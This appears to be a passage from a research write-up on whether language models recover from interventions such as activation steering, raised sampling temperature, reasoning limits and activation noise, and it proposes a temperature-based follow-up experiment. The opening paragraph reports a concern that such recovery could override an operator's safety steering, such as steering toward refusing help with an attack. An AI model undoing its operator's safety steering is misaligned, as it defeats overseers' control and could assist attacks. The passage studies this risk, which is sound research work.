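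Returning to the user's question despite steering can be unsafe. If a user asks for help with an attack and the operator steers the model toward refusing, recovery would mean helping the user. McKenzie and colleagues warn that recovery could protect a model against hostile steering or interfere with useful safety steering, because the model can't distinguish between them. They haven't yet tested steering that bears on safety.

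Some global settings also produce text that is visibly wrong for the question. At a very high temperature, an answer about closets can turn into nonsense. A model might start again, but the sampler would draw the new attempt at the same temperature, so it would probably break down too. Moderate changes are harder to notice. An answer at T = 0.3 looks ordinary because the loss of variety shows only in a comparison of many answers to the same question, and the model has only one.

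Whether an output looks wrong also depends on the request, because strange words aren't evidence of a high temperature if the user asked for a crazy sentence.

A limit on reasoning often provides a clearer standard, because the problem is still unsolved when the reasoning stops. In earlier experiments, models compensated for this global setting by working through the problem in their answers. Noise in activations or routing is an intermediate case, because the model can correct a visible error in its text but has nothing to react to when the noise produces a plausible wrong fact.

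So for both global settings and content interventions, having a reference point can depend on whether the effects show in the text. Researchers could test this by repeating the steering experiment with temperature in place of the vector. They would raise the temperature until first attempts scored about 30, count the restarts, and then give the same damaged openings to the model at its normal temperature. If the model recovered about as often at both temperatures, the damaged text would be enough to explain the restarts. More frequent recovery at the higher temperature would suggest that the model was also responding to the setting, although the extra randomness could produce some restarts by chance.
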